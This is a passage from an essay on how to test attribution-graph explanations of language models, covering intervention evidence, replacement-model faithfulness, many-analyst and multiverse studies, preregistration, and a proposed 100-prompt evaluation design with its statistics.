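An intervention tests a graph only if the result could contradict the graph. The direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the graph, and is guaranteed to match if the researchers choose the second feature's layer as the end layer.

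In the couplet, suppressing the rhyme features on the new-line token should reduce "rabbit" there more or less automatically, so that reduction is weaker evidence for the graph than the change in the last word of the line. The change in the wording before the last word is stronger evidence still, because a graph could be right about the direct connection from the rhyme features to "rabbit" and wrong about both of these later effects.

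In their broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another and the measured effect. They ignored the direction of each effect because influence scores have no sign, so the correlation does not show whether the graph correctly predicted an increase or a decrease. They also applied each change to a feature over three layers, starting at the feature's own. Some of the affected features lie within those layers, where the direct effects are nearly bound to match the graph, so the correlation may be lower for more distant features alone.

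A stricter test compares the local replacement model with the original. If both models use the same mechanism, the same disturbance should spread through them in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness. They disturbed both versions of the 18-layer model at a single token and compared the resulting changes, layer by layer, using cosine similarity. A similarity of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

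One layer after the disturbance, the similarity was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees). The normalised squared error, which also reflects the size of the changes, was about 0.4. Agreement declined over later layers as errors accumulated. The errors in size could become extreme, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect this happens because the local model keeps its scaling factors fixed, while the original model adjusts them after a disturbance.

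Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decline seems at odds with the success of their case studies, and suspect several factors are involved. One likely reason is that the case studies use an easier test. They change whole groups of features, use the layer with the largest effect, and mainly check whether the result moves in the expected direction. A graph can pass that test even if it predicts the size of distant effects poorly.

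The decline matters for the couplet because the path from the new-line token to "rabbit" runs through many layers and across several words, so the arrows in the graph are weak evidence. The rewritten lines are stronger evidence because they come from the original model.

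## Random prompts and recorded choices

A successful intervention shows that a mechanism operates in one case. To find out how often attribution graphs lead to correct explanations, researchers would need prompts that nobody chose for their results and a record of every choice in the analysis. Ameisen and colleagues published a random set of prompts, but for a different purpose. Researchers in other sciences have measured how much analysts' choices affect results, and a few interpretability researchers now fix their choices in advance.

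### The 260-prompt evaluation set

To evaluate graphs for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues took short sequences at random from the Pile, a large public collection of text, leaving out its books. They kept only target tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" ones. Because graphs take a lot of resources to generate, they used 260 prompts.

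Ameisen and colleagues published graphs for samples of both unselected text and prompts they wrote while developing the method. One unselected prompt ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". Another is about paying students to work in a lab "over the" summer. The prompts the team wrote are much tidier, such as "Mexico:peso :: Europe:" and "7 14 21 28 35".

Although the random prompts were not chosen for their readable graphs, the confidence filter excludes every prompt that the model gets wrong or answers with high confidence. It would exclude the prompt that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin" at 98% confidence. The set also covers only the 18-layer model, while the estimate that a quarter of prompts give insight comes from the paper on Haiku.

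The researchers used the set mainly to compare transcoders. They plotted average completeness and replacement scores for unpruned graphs, and found that the biggest improvement came from switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders. Larger transcoders also scored better, with diminishing returns. (The scores of 0.80 and 0.61 given earlier for the prompt about patent examiners are not averages, and that prompt is on the hand-written list.)

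These figures don't measure how often a person would reach a correct explanation. Software calculates the scores before anyone reads the graph, so a feature counts as explained even if nobody can tell what it responds to. Both scores would stay the same if a reader mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for "sum = _5", or if attention were left unexplained. Averages also don't show how much the graphs vary, since a mean replacement score of 0.6 could come from graphs that all score 0.6 or from a mixture of 0.9s and 0.3s. The 50% match on next tokens is no better a guide to correct explanations, because the replacement model can produce the right token through the wrong computation.

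Random prompts also make it harder to say what counts as insight. A graph might show that "optically" leads to "coupled" because the two words often occur together in patents. That explanation could be correct, but the researchers probably would not have called it satisfying.

### Many analysts, one dataset

The most direct way to measure the effect of analysts' choices is to give many analysts the same data. In *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams examined whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not.

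Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) did something similar with brain scans in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. They asked 70 teams to test the same nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular brain region, using data from 108 people who made decisions about gambles (described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*). No two teams chose the same workflow.

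*The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, lists the share of teams that answered yes to each hypothesis, which ranges from 5.7% to 84.3%. On one hypothesis, 37.1% of teams (26 of 70) said yes, so two teams picked at random would disagree about 47% of the time. At 5.7%, they would disagree about 11% of the time.

Bias and incompetence do not seem to account for this kind of spread. Silberzahn and colleagues found that the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain the differences. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* reports that 71 teams reached 89 conclusions, of which 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data could not test it. Competence and potential confirmation bias did not explain this variation either. Keeping analysts of attribution graphs unaware of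 the expected answer would be worthwhile, but their results might still differ widely.

Research groups do sometimes agree, however. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of a method that measures brain activity with light, researchers submitted 38 analyses. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the first dataset.

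There appears to be no published study in which many analysts independently label and group the same attribution graph. Such a study would be fairly easy to run because the graphs are public. If two analysts draw different diagrams, they can look for an intervention for which the diagrams imply different results and run it on the model. The teams that studied referees could not settle their disagreements this way, because they could not change a player's skin tone and replay the match.

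### Running every reasonable analysis

A single team can also vary its own choices through a multiverse analysis, in which it lists the reasonable options at each step and runs every combination. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues, who applied it to choices in data processing. Researchers often display the results as a specification curve, which *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes as an ordered curve of estimates shown with the decisions behind each.

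The number of combinations grows quickly. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) used 960 combinations of choices, including the machine-learning method and the statistical test, to reanalyse one study in computational social science.

For an attribution graph, consider the swap of "Texas" for "California". A team could try two transcoders, three pruning thresholds, two sets of groups, two rules for choosing the layer and three steering factors, for a total of

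$$2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 72$$

analyses. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model answers "Sacramento" in 60 of them, and that the 12 failures are exactly those that combine the weakest steering factor with one of the layer rules. The result would then depend on how the team intervened but not on the transcoder, the threshold or the groups. A bare success rate of 83% would hide this. *IPMAN* makes a related complaint, that current charts give readers too little help in seeing how the choices affect the results.

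*CIRCUS* varied only the pruning thresholds, but other settings can matter as much. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that changing two settings of a circuit-search method on a Llama model reduced the overlap with the typical circuit to 0.086.

Mahale turns the idea into a reporting rule intended for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A developer would list every defensible setting, use published code to convert each resulting circuit into a statement, and report the share of analyses that give the most common statement. If regulators tolerate 20% disagreement, that share would have to be at least 80%. In the GPT-2 study it was 41.1%. The developer would also report how many analyses produced no circuit.

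A multiverse analysis is reliable only if its options are well chosen. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that the approach assumes every pipeline is correct. The list of options can mislead by including a poor one, which can make a sound result look fragile, or by omitting a good one, which can hide that a result is fragile. The 72 analyses would also all concern one prompt, so they would not show how often the model uses an intermediate step on other prompts.

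### Preregistration in interpretability

*Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI research should adopt preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and decision rules before seeing the data. It notes that the field's publishing venues do not require preregistration.

Some interpretability papers from 2026 use preregistration. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels its analyses as preregistered, exploratory, post hoc or pilot. In one preregistered test, a model gained 6.4 percentage points on variants of a set of maths problems. The plan required 8.25 points, so the paper lists the result as unclear. Without a plan, the paper could easily have presented the gain as a success.

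Other papers show how a plan can keep an unwelcome result from being hidden. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tried to support a prediction about feature geometry in a Gemma model and found the reverse. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) specified a conclusion for each possible outcome before collecting data. Its first three tests all failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. Mahale drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible direction of the result.

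A good record also includes changes to the plan. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines automated methods for evaluating feature descriptions, lists its deviations from the plan and when the researchers decided on them. For example, they discarded one set of text samples before scoring it because the way it was constructed distributed positions unevenly.

None of these papers is a collection of attribution graph case studies. Broader proposals address the problem of selection more directly. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared standards and a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results. As motivation, they describe two papers that reached contradictory conclusions about one behaviour, and a third that found both were partly right but could not be compared because of their methods.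 To avoid cherry-picking, they advise evaluating on random or full slices of the data and reporting the negative cases. The guidelines in their main text do not mention blinding.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes that interpretability researchers submit their code and other materials in a standard form along with the written paper. It tests an automated evaluator on 30 research outputs by humans and AI agents. Such an evaluation could reveal a mismatch between the code and the claims, but it could reveal prompts that researchers tried and left out of the paper only if the materials include them.

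*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for behavioural studies that would also suit attribution graphs. Researchers commit to the exact model, settings and prompts, disclose any pilot tests, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. Disclosing pilots is especially important with language models, because a timestamp shows when a team wrote its plan but not whether it had already run the model.

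### A design with 100 prompts

The following design combines these precautions to estimate how often attribution graphs give a correct explanation.

| Decision | Rule set in advance |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 text sequences drawn at random from a named source, after the plan is public |
| Graph | One transcoder, with thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges |
| Annotation | Two people work separately for up to two hours per graph; each labels and groups features, draws the main path and predicts the effect of one intervention |
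| Intervention | A third person runs both predictions with a fixed layer rule and steering factor, and repeats them with random features |
| Success | Both annotators describe the same main steps, and both predicted effects occur and exceed those of the random features |
| Report | All 100 graphs, with a reason for each failure |

What the result describes depends on the source of the prompts. It would describe ordinary text if they were sampled from the Pile, or how people use a chatbot if they were sampled from conversations. To show that nobody had looked at the graphs before choosing the prompts, the team could publish its plan and then use the next day's lottery numbers as the random seed for drawing them.

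As in the Haiku study, the annotators finish grouping before anyone intervenes, but they still know the prompt. In a stricter version, they would label features from several graphs in mixed order and see each prompt only when they start grouping. This would make some features harder to label, because analysts sometimes need a feature's role in the graph to understand it.

Suppose that 25 of the 100 graphs meet the success rule. A standard 95% interval for a share *p̂* in a sample of *n* is

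$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With *p̂* = 0.25 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 18% to 34%. That is wide, but it would rule out a true rate of 10% or 50% for the chosen source of prompts. Halving the width would take about four times as many prompts.

The rule for disagreements between annotators could matter as much as the sample size. Suppose that each annotator, judged alone, succeeds on 25 graphs, but only 15 of these are the same. The success rate is then 15% if both must succeed and 35% if one is enough. The two annotators' results match on 80 of the 100 graphs (15 shared successes and 65 shared failures), which sounds high. But if their successes were unrelated, they would still match on 62.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

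$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} \approx 0.47$$

on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale's results show how misleading raw agreement can be. Pairs of GPT-2 circuits matched on 60% of examples, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong, but kappa was only 0.015.

Lindsey and colleagues say a successful graph takes one to two hours, so the study would take each annotator 100 to 200 hours, or about two and a half to five working weeks. The two-hour limit keeps failed graphs from raising this total. Automated annotation could reduce the time if people checked a random subset of its graphs.

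This would give a success rate for a known set of prompts, but not the frequency of any mechanism. If 5 of the 100 graphs showed planning, the interval for the rate of planning that a graph can reveal would be about 2% to 11%. The model might also plan on many of the 75 prompts without a successful graph. The recorded reasons for failure would at least show how many of those graphs failed because of attention, error nodes or disagreement between the annotators.

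### Exploration on separate prompts

A serious objection to applying such rules everywhere is that exploratory research does not need a random sample, because it aims to find mechanisms rather than count them. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare mechanisms. If one text sequence in 1,000 were a rhyming couplet, a sample of 100 would contain no couplets about 90% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues would probably not have discovered planning in poems by random sampling.

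A fixed plan can also lead people to overlook surprises. Annotators who have two hours to draw one main path may ignore an odd group of features beside it. Under a success rule written for familiar mechanisms, a new kind of mechanism could even count as a failure. *Reproducibility* cites evidence that preregistration can increase stress and lengthen projects, although researchers recommend it overall.

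Lan and colleagues take the objection seriously. They think a new field benefits from starting out free-form and flexible, and they want guidelines to cover only minimal requirements. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), drawing on its own work with small models, instead credits three of the project's most useful results to numerical thresholds fixed in advance, because a missed threshold was a definite failure that nobody could explain away.

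Researchers can also explore and estimate on separate prompts. While exploring, they choose prompts freely, adjust thresholds and follow anything interesting. They then write down what they think they have found and test it on new prompts, much as machine-learning researchers develop a system on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another. The prompts have to be new because a team that has adjusted its rules until they work on 50 graphs will overestimate how well they work in general if it tests them on the same graphs.

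For poems, the researchers could use the carrot couplet in the first stage to define planning. A poem would count as planned if a feature on the new-line token represents the last word of the next line, and suppressing that feature at a fixed strength changes the word. They could then draw 100 first lines at random from a collection of couplets and apply the definition to each. This would replace "about half of the poems" with a rate measured on a known sample by a known rule. They could still investigate anything unexpected in the new graphs and report it as exploratory.
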